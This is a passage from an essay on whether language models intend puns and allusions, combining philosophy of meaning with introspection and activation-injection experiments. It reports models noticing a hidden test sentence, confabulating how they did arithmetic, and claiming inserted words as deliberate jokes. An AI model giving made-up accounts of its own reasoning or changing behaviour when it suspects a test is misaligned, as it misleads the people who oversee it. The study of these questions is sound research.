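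Strawson therefore added a fourth intention, that the audience should recognise the second one. He suspected that someone could construct a counterexample to this longer list too, and to every later extension of it. He thought the added intentions were attempts to capture the idea that communicative intentions are overt, meaning that the speaker could openly admit to them. Insinuation fails this condition because the audience is supposed "to suspect, but not more than suspect" what the speaker intends. The lilac remark could easily be an insinuation, since it hints at Eliot but the model can always say, if the user asks, that it was talking about frost.

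A concealed test can still be deliberate. The man with the handkerchief left it there on purpose, although he meant nothing by it. Similarly, if a model planted the lilac remark as a test, it might have meant the sentence as both gardening advice and an allusion, and intended the test without meaning it in Grice's sense. Grice held that if a speaker gives a man information in order to get him to do something, that further aim is not part of what the speaker meant. Wanting to find out what the user notices is a further aim of this sort. The remark itself doesn't communicate the test, so evidence of a test would have to come from how the model chose its words and what it did with her reply.

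### Whether an unintended echo is an allusion

The lilac remark resembles the opening of *The Waste Land*, no matter what produced it. Long before language models existed, people disagreed about whether such a resemblance is enough to make a remark an allusion.

The philosopher William Irwin, in *Against Intertextuality*, calls an allusion "an intended indirect reference". He had already argued in "What Is an Allusion?" (2001) that it must also call up associations. Holt thinks "the gloomy Dane" is too direct to count under Irwin's definition, because it simply stands in for Hamlet's name. Holloway (2025) lists Irwin among the "extreme" intentionalists. The strongest intentionalists hold that an author's intentions are both necessary and sufficient to fix what a work means. On Irwin's view, the model's use of "cruel" is an allusion only if the model, or someone behind it, intended the reference.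 If the model wrote "cruel" only because of late frosts, the user has just noticed a resemblance.

Göran Hermerén's conditions, which Holt quotes, are stricter. The artist must intend to make people think of the earlier work, people must actually think of it, and they must recognise that the artist intended this. A published poem has many readers, some of whom will probably meet the last two conditions, but a private chat has only one. If she misses the reference, it is not an allusion under Hermerén's conditions, even if the model carefully planned it. This is awkward for a test of whether readers notice allusions, because anything the reader missed would not count as an allusion.

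By contrast, *Allusions* (1996), an essay on poetry, quotes a criterion on which an allusion is something that some readers may fail to notice. Strawson discusses a similar disagreement about speech in examining the theory of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that nobody has been warned unless the audience understands the words as a warning. Strawson replies that a man can make a bequest even if nobody ever reads his will, and suggests that in standard cases the speaker only has to aim to be understood. If Hermerén's conditions likewise required only that the writer aim to be understood, they would allow for an allusion that its only reader missed.

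Ziva Ben-Porat's 1976 theory treats allusion as a way of linking two texts. As *Allusions* summarises it, the reader recognises a marker, identifies the text it evokes, revises her first interpretation of the passage, and then uses the evoked text to interpret more of what she is reading. In the garden example, the marker is a sentence that combines April, cruelty and lilacs, and the evoked text is *The Waste Land*. The user might then take "cruel" to refer to the pain of coming back to life, as it does in Eliot, and not just to frost. The poem also describes spring rain stirring dull roots, so even the model's later advice about drainage may start to sound literary. She can take all these steps whether or not the model intended them, and her reading of the drainage advice goes beyond anything a writer could have had in mind.

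In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They wrote that the poem "belongs to the public", and that critics should find its meaning in its words and in what the language and culture make of them. One of their examples is a scholar who traced the images in Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" to books Coleridge had read, including *Bartram's Travels*. They replied that knowing he had read Bartram has little to do with the poem. By the same reasoning, knowing that a model's training data included *The Waste Land* might explain where the lilac remark came from, but not what it means.

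Wimsatt and Beardsley applied this to Eliot, who published notes explaining many of the allusions in *The Waste Land*. According to Literariness' *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley* (2018), they thought that if readers don't feel the force of an allusion in the poem, a note can't supply it. So if the user reads the lilac remark as plain advice, the model doesn't improve the remark by explaining two turns later that it had been thinking of Eliot.

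The model's intention may still matter, for two reasons. First, *The Intentional Fallacy* is about poems, which it contrasts with practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention. Advice about when to plant lilacs is a practical message. Second, the paper's argument concerns how to read and judge a text, so it leaves open whether the writer alluded to Eliot on purpose, which is the question here. Wimsatt and Beardsley never denied that poets have intentions. They quote another critic's remark that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". A language model's words come from a network and a random draw, so the comparison with a hat is closer than they could have expected, and a later section asks whether such words mean anything at all.

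### What a test of noticing needs

An echo is well suited to testing a reader. Kinsley points out that when a writer names an author or a character, readers who don't recognize the name know they are missing something. But they can miss an echo without knowing there was one. If they catch it, they have discovered it themselves, which is why an explanatory footnote spoils some of the pleasure.

A writer can include an allusion without testing whether the reader will notice it. In a test, the writer is unsure whether she will notice and has some interest in finding out. What the writer does next should also depend on the result, although a person might test a friend out of idle curiosity and do nothing with the answer. If a language model's test didn't affect what it did next, its behaviour would show no sign of the test, and an experimenter could only hope to find evidence in its reasoning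 text or activations.

A small calculation shows how these requirements fit together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that further literary jokes are worth 2 to the model if the user knows Eliot and cost it 2 if she doesn't, while plain gardening talk is worth 0. Let $p$ be the probability, as the model represents it, that she knows Eliot. Without finding out, the model can continue with literary jokes, which are worth $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$ on average, or it can stick to gardening. If it finds out first, it can save the jokes for a user who knows Eliot, which is worth $2p$. The value of finding out is the difference:

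$$V(p) = 2p - \max(4p - 2,\; 0)$$

This is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, only 0.2 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the model is already certain. It is also 0 if the model would continue the same way whatever the user said. An allusion meant as a test therefore makes most sense when the reader might or might not notice it, while one meant only to please her makes most sense when she is sure to notice.

The calculation assumes that her reply reveals whether she noticed, but readers often enjoy a joke and say nothing. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5, that every user who knows Eliot notices the echo, and that half of those mention it. If she doesn't mention it, the probability that she noticed is still

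$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A writer who really wanted to know might then try a second, plainer hint.

### Varying the reader

An experimenter could use this difference between pleasing and testing by varying what the user says about herself early in the garden conversation. She would say that she teaches modern poetry, that she read some modern poetry years ago and has forgotten most of it, or that she has never read any. The experimenter would run each version many times and count how often the model's advice about the lilacs echoes Eliot. The table gives the expected pattern for each explanation.

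| Explanation of the lilac remark | User teaches modern poetry | User has forgotten most of it | User has never read any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence or recalled text | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate |
| Allusion for her to enjoy | Most often | Less often | Seldom |
| Test of whether she notices | Seldom | Most often | Seldom |

Echoes may be too rare to count, but with an open model, the experimenter could instead stop the reply after "April is a" and compare the probability of "cruel" as the next word with that of "bad" or "poor".

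All three versions mention modern poetry, because the phrase alone could make lines by Eliot more likely. The phrase might still have a stronger effect next to "teaches" than next to "never", so the experimenter should add versions in which the same descriptions apply to the user's neighbour, who won't see the conversation. If the echo becomes more common when the neighbour teaches poetry, the cause is the topic and not the reader. Replacing the lilacs with hydrangeas would show whether the model tends to call April "cruel" once poetry has come up, even without the lilacs.

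Next, the experimenter would vary the user's reaction to the lilac remark. In one version she replies "out of the dead land, I know", in another "autumn it is, then", and in a third she asks what is cruel about April. If the model was testing her, its next reply should depend on her answer, perhaps with more literary jokes in the first case and a plainer hint or none at all in the others. But any capable chatbot will talk about Eliot with a user who has just quoted him, so a reply that fits her reaction is very weak evidence that the model was testing her.

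A more telling experiment would make it impossible for the user to react. Suppose that before the model answers the question about lilacs, the user says that she will read its next reply but can't write back. She could enjoy an allusion as much as before, but an allusion meant to test her would be pointless because the model would never learn the result. If echoes of Eliot become much rarer in this version, and unrelated jokes don't, the model was probably writing the echoes partly to see her answer.

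### What models represent about the person they talk to

These experiments are worth running only if models represent something about their readers. The most relevant evidence is from a preprint by an independent researcher. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether a model represents what people want when they share something they have made. In one version of a message, the sender says she is proud of it, and in the other she asks for blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

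In all six open models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, linear probes on the activations just before the reply predicted with 100% accuracy whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, even for phrasings not used to train the probes. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 48% on the same phrasings, about chance.

In a harder version, the sender never says what she wants, but mentions that the object is a birthday present for her mother or that it is going into her portfolio. The probes were still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier. The probes might have detected only that birthday messages are warmer in tone than portfolio messages, so Kwon trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, and vice versa. Their accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%, still above chance.

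Three of the six models often failed to act on information that the probes could detect. When the sender only wanted recognition, these three left unrequested advice out of 57% to 65% of their replies, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Telling one of the weaker models to consider what the sender was looking for lowered its rate from 65% to 45%.

Steering raised the rates of the three weaker models to between 85% and 98%. In one of two checks, the learned change had a larger effect than any of 48 random changes of the same size. But two of the steered models also withheld criticism from most of the people who had bluntly asked for it. For a different pair of wishes, wanting a difficulty heard or wanting it solved, the probes worked moderately well, but steering did no better than random changes.

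Kwon's study makes it plausible that even fairly small models represent something about what the person they are answering wants. Since that person will also read the reply, this is a start towards representing a reader. To plant an allusion, a model must also represent what the reader knows and is likely to notice, and Kwon did not test for that. Even if a probe could detect "this user may not know Eliot", the model might ignore that information when writing about lilacs, just as the three weaker models often ignored what the sender wanted.

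### The pizza sentence

In the best-known case of a language model commenting on a hidden test, the model was the reader and a person had planted the sentence it might miss. In a "needle in a haystack" test, an experimenter places one sentence in a large amount of unrelated text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. *I think you're testing me* (aimodels-fyi, 2024) relays an account of such a test that Alex Albert of Anthropic gave in March 2024, on the day the company released Claude 3 Opus. The hidden sentence was about pizza toppings. Claude found it and added that it was so out of place that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether Claude was paying attention.

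Claude guessed correctly that Albert's team was covertly testing it. But it could have learned to make this remark whenever something seems out of place, because many texts about language models describe such tests and people often explain odd sentences as jokes or tricks. The experimenters could have checked by also putting the pizza sentence in a collection of recipes, where it belongs, and by using documents with a stray sentence left in by an editing mistake. A model that suspected a test in all three cases would have a habit of suspecting tests. If it suspected one only when the sentence was out of place, it would at least be responding to the oddity, although it still couldn't tell a test from a mistake.

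Recognising a test also requires less of a model than setting one. Claude had to notice that the sentence didn't fit and produce a plausible reason for it. To test its user in the same way, it would have had to choose a sentence that she might or might not catch, then treat her reply as the result. The brief search mentioned earlier found no first-hand user reports of a model doing that.

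## Asking the model whether it meant the joke

After "thyme will tell", the user could ask whether the model had been saving the pun since its first reply. The model might answer, "Yes, I was wondering when you would notice." We would usually believe a friend who said that, but it is weak evidence from a language model, because a model that had planned nothing could easily give the same answer.

When the model answers, it can draw on the whole conversation, including both mentions of thyme, so it can find the setup the same way the user did. It has also learned from novels, interviews and forum threads how people talk about their jokes, and people often claim to have been waiting for someone to notice. Mythos Preview's remark that it had been hoping for a question about Mark Fisher may have arisen this way. A user who asks with obvious delight also encourages the model to say yes, and the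 wording of a question can affect a model's verdict, as it did when GPT-5.1 judged fake puns.

The word "wondering" is also doubtful because the network runs only while it processes text or writes a reply, so nothing in it is waiting while the user types. At most, it could represent the unnoticed joke each time it answers a question about slugs.

### Explanations made up afterwards

Models also give false accounts of how they did tasks that involve no joke. In the study that found the planned "rabbit", Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers' trace of the computation showed a different method. Some features estimated the size of the sum, while others computed its last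 digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together, the two results gave 95.

A likely reason is that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another. Training favoured any internal method that produced the right digits, but the explanations in the training text came from people, who carry the 1. Similarly, a model could produce puns by one process and, when asked how it produced them, imitate the explanations comedians give.

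Psychologists call sincere but made-up explanations confabulation, and people give them too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what would cause it, much as an observer would. But they accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do. So the study gives little reason to doubt a friend who says she planned a pun, although she may be wrong about what made her think of it.

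A language model may claim a joke that it didn't write. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and secretly replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as they wrote. In one trial, where the replacement was "scarf", Gemma 3 27B remarked on the odd word, still gave the right answer, and explained, "I was trying to be playful". In another, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!"

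Each model went through 10,100 trials. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, but fewer than one in a thousand said that a word had been replaced. This is unsurprising because nobody had told the models that tampering was possible or asked them about it. The invented excuses matter more here, although Cetoli gives them only as examples and doesn't count how often models claimed to be joking. If a model can explain "scarf", a word someone else inserted, as its own playfulness, it can do the same with an accidental pun.

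### The "bread" experiment

A model's answer may still sometimes depend on what went on inside it. The experiment closest to the user's question is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind as they read it. He prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually said, correctly, that they had not meant it.

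He then repeated the conversation with one change inside the network. To get an activation pattern for bread, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h_{\text{other words}}$$

He added this pattern to the activations for the sentence before the prefilled word. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as intended. It also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one printed example, the reason was so strained that the model backed away from it. In another, with a different word, the reason was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently.

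Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the word an accident. Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Adding the pattern for some other random word tested whether any disturbance would make the model accept "bread". The effect depended on a match between the pattern and the prefilled word.
- Adding the bread pattern only to the later question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", had no similar effect. So the pattern had to be there before the word, and didn't work just by making bread prominent when the model answered.
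- Asking the model to copy out the sentence tested whether the added pattern had garbled its reading of the text.

He compared nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, using the layer and strength that worked best in each. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of them, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. With only 50 pairs, the best of many settings will look somewhat better than it is, so small effects in the weaker models may be partly luck.

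Lindsey lists other limits. He used only one or a few wordings of each prompt, and the answers may depend heavily on the wording. Models never encounter injected patterns in training or ordinary use. The pattern for bread may also carry other meanings. The Claude models differ in so many ways that it is hard to explain why some do better. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on these models.

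### What the model's answer can tell us

A model's answer to "Did you mean it?" can depend on its internal state before it acted, as well as on the text of the conversation. In this experiment, the text was identical with and without the injection, so the different answers must have come from the earlier activations. Lindsey thinks the network may compare the word in the reply with what it had been about to write.

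The same result shows how to fool the model. It had not chosen "bread" in either version, but planting a pattern made it claim that it had and give a motive. A human friend could make a similar mistake if someone else had given her the idea of bread, but she would at least have said the word herself.

The model also can't use the comparison to determine who wrote the word. As with a prefilled setup, the same text leaves the network in the same state whoever wrote it, so the model can judge only whether it was likely to produce the word.

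A check like this can also mislead for puns. In a conversation about herbs, the model would have plenty of activity for "thyme" before the last reply, so the word would pass even if the model had never connected it with "time". The model could then be right that it meant to write "thyme" but wrong that it meant the pun. In Anscombe's terms, the act would be intentional under the description "writing 'thyme'" but not under the description "making a pun".

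In a follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied when the comparison takes place. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write about a subject and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. One prompt let the model choose the subject ("Think of a food"), and a paired prompt named it ("Describe haggis"). When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open prompt, the model usually noticed. When they also replaced the stored activations for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt, the model stopped reporting a prefill. The probability that it would report one fell below 1% for four of the five subjects tested this way. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen another food, the haggis activations could make it report a prefill that had never happened.

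The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when it needs it for the verdict, rather than keeping a record as it writes. If the same holds for jokes, a model that says "I was wondering when you would notice" could have first made the comparison when the user asked.

The swap replaced the question as well as the stored activations that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe as the model's intent. The verdicts may therefore depend on whether the answer fits the question. Even someone who doesn't know what the writer intended would find an answer about pizza wrong after "Describe haggis" and "Haggis is" natural. The "bread" experiment kept the question the same, so it is better evidence that something like an earlier intention affects the answer.

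### Noticing that something is odd

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their networks and asked whether they detected one. With injections at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. He counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models reported one.

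A "no" from the model is not conclusive either. In one failed trial, researchers injected the pattern for "ocean" into a model, which denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the model's words without the model reporting it. In the same way, a pun's second meaning could guide the choice of word and the model could sincerely deny it afterwards.

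We shouldn't apply the 20% figure to the "bread" experiment. Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, but injecting there had no effect on whether it disowned prefilled words. Injecting just past the halfway point had the largest effect on that. Lindsey concludes that the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

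*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the concept correctly in 1% to 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

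Two further experiments distinguish detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen replied, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in later layers. The correct names had apparently come from the injection continuing to push Qwen to talk about the concept during its reply. Wrong names also typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared later. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices something unusual and then makes up what it was.

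They also found that injections could make Qwen agree with strange claims. In 29% of its coherent answers at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it answered yes when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it probably did detect some injections at that setting. But at many other layers, it reported injections in another model as often as in itself.

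Singh and colleagues doubt that even the detection is specific to the model's internal state. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, without anyone editing its activations. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual.

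The latest replication, *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), tested six models that process both images and text. With a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept in 35% of trials. When the researchers injected the same patterns but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3%. So the push towards a concept doesn't fully explain how this model names it, unless a few words it tends to give crowded out the concept in the second test. Four of the other five models did no better when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word. The fifth couldn't be compared because it didn't follow the format of the first-word question. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injections but named only 3% of the concepts.

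Small changes also made Gemma perform worse. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 35% to 3%. When the instructions were reworded, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, although nobody had injected one. It named "temptation" for a picture of an apple and "loyalty" for a dog, presenting ordinary associations with the pictures as thoughts injected into it.

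A model asked about "thyme will tell" could make the same mistake, since the phrase suggests a joke to anyone who reads it. Its answer may also be partly right. "Yes, that was deliberate" could depend on the state of the network before it wrote the pun, while "I was calling back to my first reply" could be an explanation the model made up from the transcript.

### Asking about puns of known origin

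To learn how far to trust a model that says it meant a pun, an experimenter has to ask it about puns whose origin she already knows.

- Guided puns: the model wrote them, and other tests, such as the one with the German translation, show that the double meaning helped to select the word.
- Accidental puns: the model wrote them, but the wording is just as common where the pun can't work. "Thyme will fill the gap" might turn out to be one.
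- Planted puns: another model wrote them, and the experimenter prefills them at points where the tested model gave them almost no probability. If she planted puns that the model was likely to write anyway, they would be no different from its own.

She would also include ordinary sentences to see whether the model claims double meanings that aren't there.

The researcher should ask a question that favours neither answer, such as "Did you choose that word for its double meaning, or is the double meaning an accident?" The wording should be the same each time, except that half of the runs should put the accident first. She shouldn't laugh or praise the joke before asking. She should ask about each pun in a separate copy of the conversation, because the model may otherwise try to be consistent with its earlier answers.

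Even if the model says it meant the pun more often for guided puns than for accidental ones, it may be judging by the text. "Thyme will tell" looks much more like a joke than "thyme will fill the gap". The experimenter should therefore give the same transcripts to a second model and ask whether the writer intended each pun. Singh and colleagues similarly require that nobody be able to pass a test of introspection using the input alone. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 puns of each kind.

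| Origin of the pun | "Yes" from the model itself | "Yes" from a second model reading the transcript |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guided | 90 | 85 |
| Accidental | 40 | 45 |
| Planted | 35 | 80 |

The tested model labels 90 guided puns and only 40 accidental ones as intended. The second model separates the two groups almost as well, so the difference may come from the text alone rather than from self-knowledge. The planted puns are more informative, because the second model labels 80 of them as intended and the tested model labels only 35. The tested model must have used something that the second model lacked.

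If a pun is equally likely to be guided or planted, a "yes" from the tested model raises the probability that it was guided from 50% to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.35} = 72\%$$

A "yes" from the second model raises the probability only to 52%. If the tested model had also claimed 80 of the planted puns, its "yes" would be about as uninformative as the second model's.

The advantage could still have two sources. The tested model might work out again what it would normally write in such a conversation, which the second model, with its different habits, can't do as well. Or it might consult the activations from before the pun, as Opus 4.1 seems to do with "bread". To tell these apart, the experimenter could take planted puns that the model says it didn't mean and inject the pattern for "time will tell" before the reply. If the model then says it meant the pun, and injecting an unrelated idiom such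 as "better late than never" doesn't have this effect, its answer depends on those earlier activations. She should also try injecting "thyme" alone. If that works equally well, the model is only checking whether it expected the word, not whether it meant the joke.

The user also suspects that the model had been planning the pun from the beginning. She can test this without access to the network. She can replace "thyme will fill the gap" with "creeping thyme will cover the bare strip", keep the pun at the end, and ask whether the model had been setting up the joke since its first reply. The edited reply contains no wordplay that could have served as a setup. If the model still says it was wondering when she would notice, she has no reason to believe the same answer about the original conversation.

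## Whose intention it would be

Suppose the experiments on the herb garden had all favoured a joke, showing that the network represented "time will tell" before it wrote "thyme", that suppressing that representation made the pun rarer, and that the model dropped the pun for users who wouldn't get it. We would then know a good deal about why the word appeared, but people could still disagree about whose joke it was. It might belong to the model, the people who wrote its training text, the company that built it, or the character it plays, or perhaps nobody intended it.

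### Predicting the model as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we often predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called this the intentional stance. Most people play against a chess computer this way. They can't work out what its circuits will do, but they can expect it to protect its queen. Interpretationists, including Dennett and Davidson, hold that anything whose behaviour this approach explains well enough really has beliefs, desires and intentions.

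Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three standards for "well enough". The explanation must predict accurately, cover many situations that we can specify independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. "The apple wanted to reach the ground" fails because we can't tell when else an apple will want to. "She wants coffee" does better, since it lets us predict that she will refuse a fifth cup and want another tomorrow. People can also take the stance towards the wrong things. Someone who spent an hour with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' sentences into questions, might have credited it with intentions, but a description of its stored patterns predicts its replies better, including its mistakes.

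An interpretationist would compare two explanations of "thyme will tell". Either the model wants to amuse the user, or it has a habit of punning whenever a herb fits an idiom. Suppose the user mentions on turn nine that her late husband planted the thyme. A model that wants to amuse her would probably answer plainly after that, while a model with the habit would still pun. If the wish to amuse predicts the model's behaviour better across many such changes, the interpretationist concludes that the model intended the pun, without having to find the intention inside the network.

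Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists have a case for crediting language models with beliefs and intentions. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about her, it may answer that she teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict most of these answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a history professor, but nobody could derive them by hand from the model's weights. Even if models have intentions, though, the pun "thyme will tell" may not be intended. Lederman and Mahowald note that beliefs and desires don't explain people's shivers or slips of the tongue, and the pun could be the model's equivalent of a slip.

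A common complaint about interpretationism is that it makes intentions too easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald accept that spiders and fish may have them too, and they don't think intentions require consciousness or intelligence. A critic who thinks intentions require more can accept all the interpretationist's predictions and still hold that the model only behaves as if it intended the pun.

### Representations and dispositions to act

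In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models represent the world. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model played those games just as well.

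Experiments like the one with the planned "rabbit" matter most to representationalists, who think that a belief or desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. On this view, the experiments bear directly on whether a model has intentions. Interpretationists care about them only as far as they help predict behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of whether a model has intentions to be easier to settle for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states.

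An intention also has to lead to action, and Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models meet this condition. They argue that producing text can count as acting, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. More recent coding agents write a plan, carry it out over many steps and revise it when a test fails.

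Their doubts are that users set the agents' goals, that each session starts without memories, and that the agents' behaviour may come from a mix of training, hidden instructions and prompts, with no clear order among their goals. These doubts are less serious for the garden joke than for most tasks. The user asked for gardening advice, so the goal of making a pun didn't come from her, although it may have come from the model's training. The joke also begins and ends in one conversation, so the model doesn't need a longer memory. And a person's sense of humour also comes from a mix of sources, such as parents, friends and television.

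Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Language models may behave very differently after a slight change of wording. If the model puns when the user asks "Will it thrive?" but never when she asks "Will it do well?", it is hard to believe that it wants to amuse her. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. The intention to pun would then belong to an agent that exists only for the length of the garden conversation.
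- One stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied behaviour. The pun would then be one way to please her. "I was wondering when you would notice" would be another, whether or not it was true.

Researchers can test the second reply. If pleasing the user is the goal, the model should stop punning once she says that puns annoy her, however she words the complaint.

### Crediting the model with a full mental life

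In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, rather than from a theory of intention. They then argue that mental states are connected, so a system that answers questions and makes suggestions must also know and want things.

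They think many sceptics reason badly. Some conclude that because a model completes text, it is just completing text, which is like dismissing a van Gogh as just pigment in oil. Others treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind, though children give irrelevant answers and take orders from imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. By the same reasoning, o3-mini's acceptance of nearly every fake pun doesn't show that it has no intentions. It is still evidence on the narrower question of whether the model can tell when a pun works.

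Following Cappelen and Dever's method, we might begin with the observation that the model made a joke, but this observation already includes the intention. There is little doubt that ChatGPT answered the question about France, but "thyme will fill the gap" could be a joke or plain advice, and a reader can't tell which by looking. So their method supports an intention behind "thyme will tell" much better than one behind "thyme will fill the gap".

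They also argue in their book that studying a network's mechanisms can't reveal its mental states, so they would give the suppression experiment much less weight than a representationalist would. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, object that we know how ChatGPT works and that Cappelen and Dever never explain what its communicative intentions could be.

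### Passing on other people's jokes

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on people's thoughts but have none of their own. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea and call it bibliotechnism. They first defend it against the objection that models write sentences that no human has written.

A photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, even if nobody meant to copy it. Its meaning is derivative, because it comes from the person who wrote the original. A new sentence can have derivative meaning too. If a program changes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false, but it has a meaning because the program copied a meaningful name and kept the grammar of a meaningful sentence. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. They write intelligible text because their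 training text was intelligible, and they would write gibberish if developers trained them on it.

If the model recalled "thyme will tell" from a garden sign, the person who wrote the sign intended the pun, and the model copied it. A new pun could be derivative in a looser sense. Human writers deliberately choose words that fit two readings, and a model trained on their jokes learns to produce such words. On this view, nobody intended the new pun, and even a positive result in the suppression experiment would only show how the model passes on the human practice of punning.

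Lederman and Mahowald then present a problem for the view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure and describe them under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him. A model can also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts. According to a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If that intention can't come from the training text, the model itself may need to have it.

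Jokes can raise the same problem. Suppose the model nicknames the user's largest slug Prufrock, after the speaker of another Eliot poem. The name already existed, but no human writer had used it for this slug.

Defenders of the library view might say that the reader gives the name its meaning by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the defenders' most promising reply but think it would attribute linguistic meaning to too many things. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word. Similarly, if a reader's understanding were enough to make a pun, "thyme will fill the gap" would become one as soon as the user noticed a second meaning.

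Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions in the interpretationist's sense. But they have some sympathy for keeping the library view and denying that the new names refer to anything. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) mention Pepp's intermediate proposal that a model might have an object in mind in some basic way that doesn't require full beliefs and intentions.

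### Are the words meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have them. If they are right, a model's words mean nothing, so they can't have two meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see that and takes her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said still seems false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have belonged to a language in which it meant something else.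 For the second premise, they argue that models learn only from text and have no information about the things that words refer to, so models can't intend to refer to those things.

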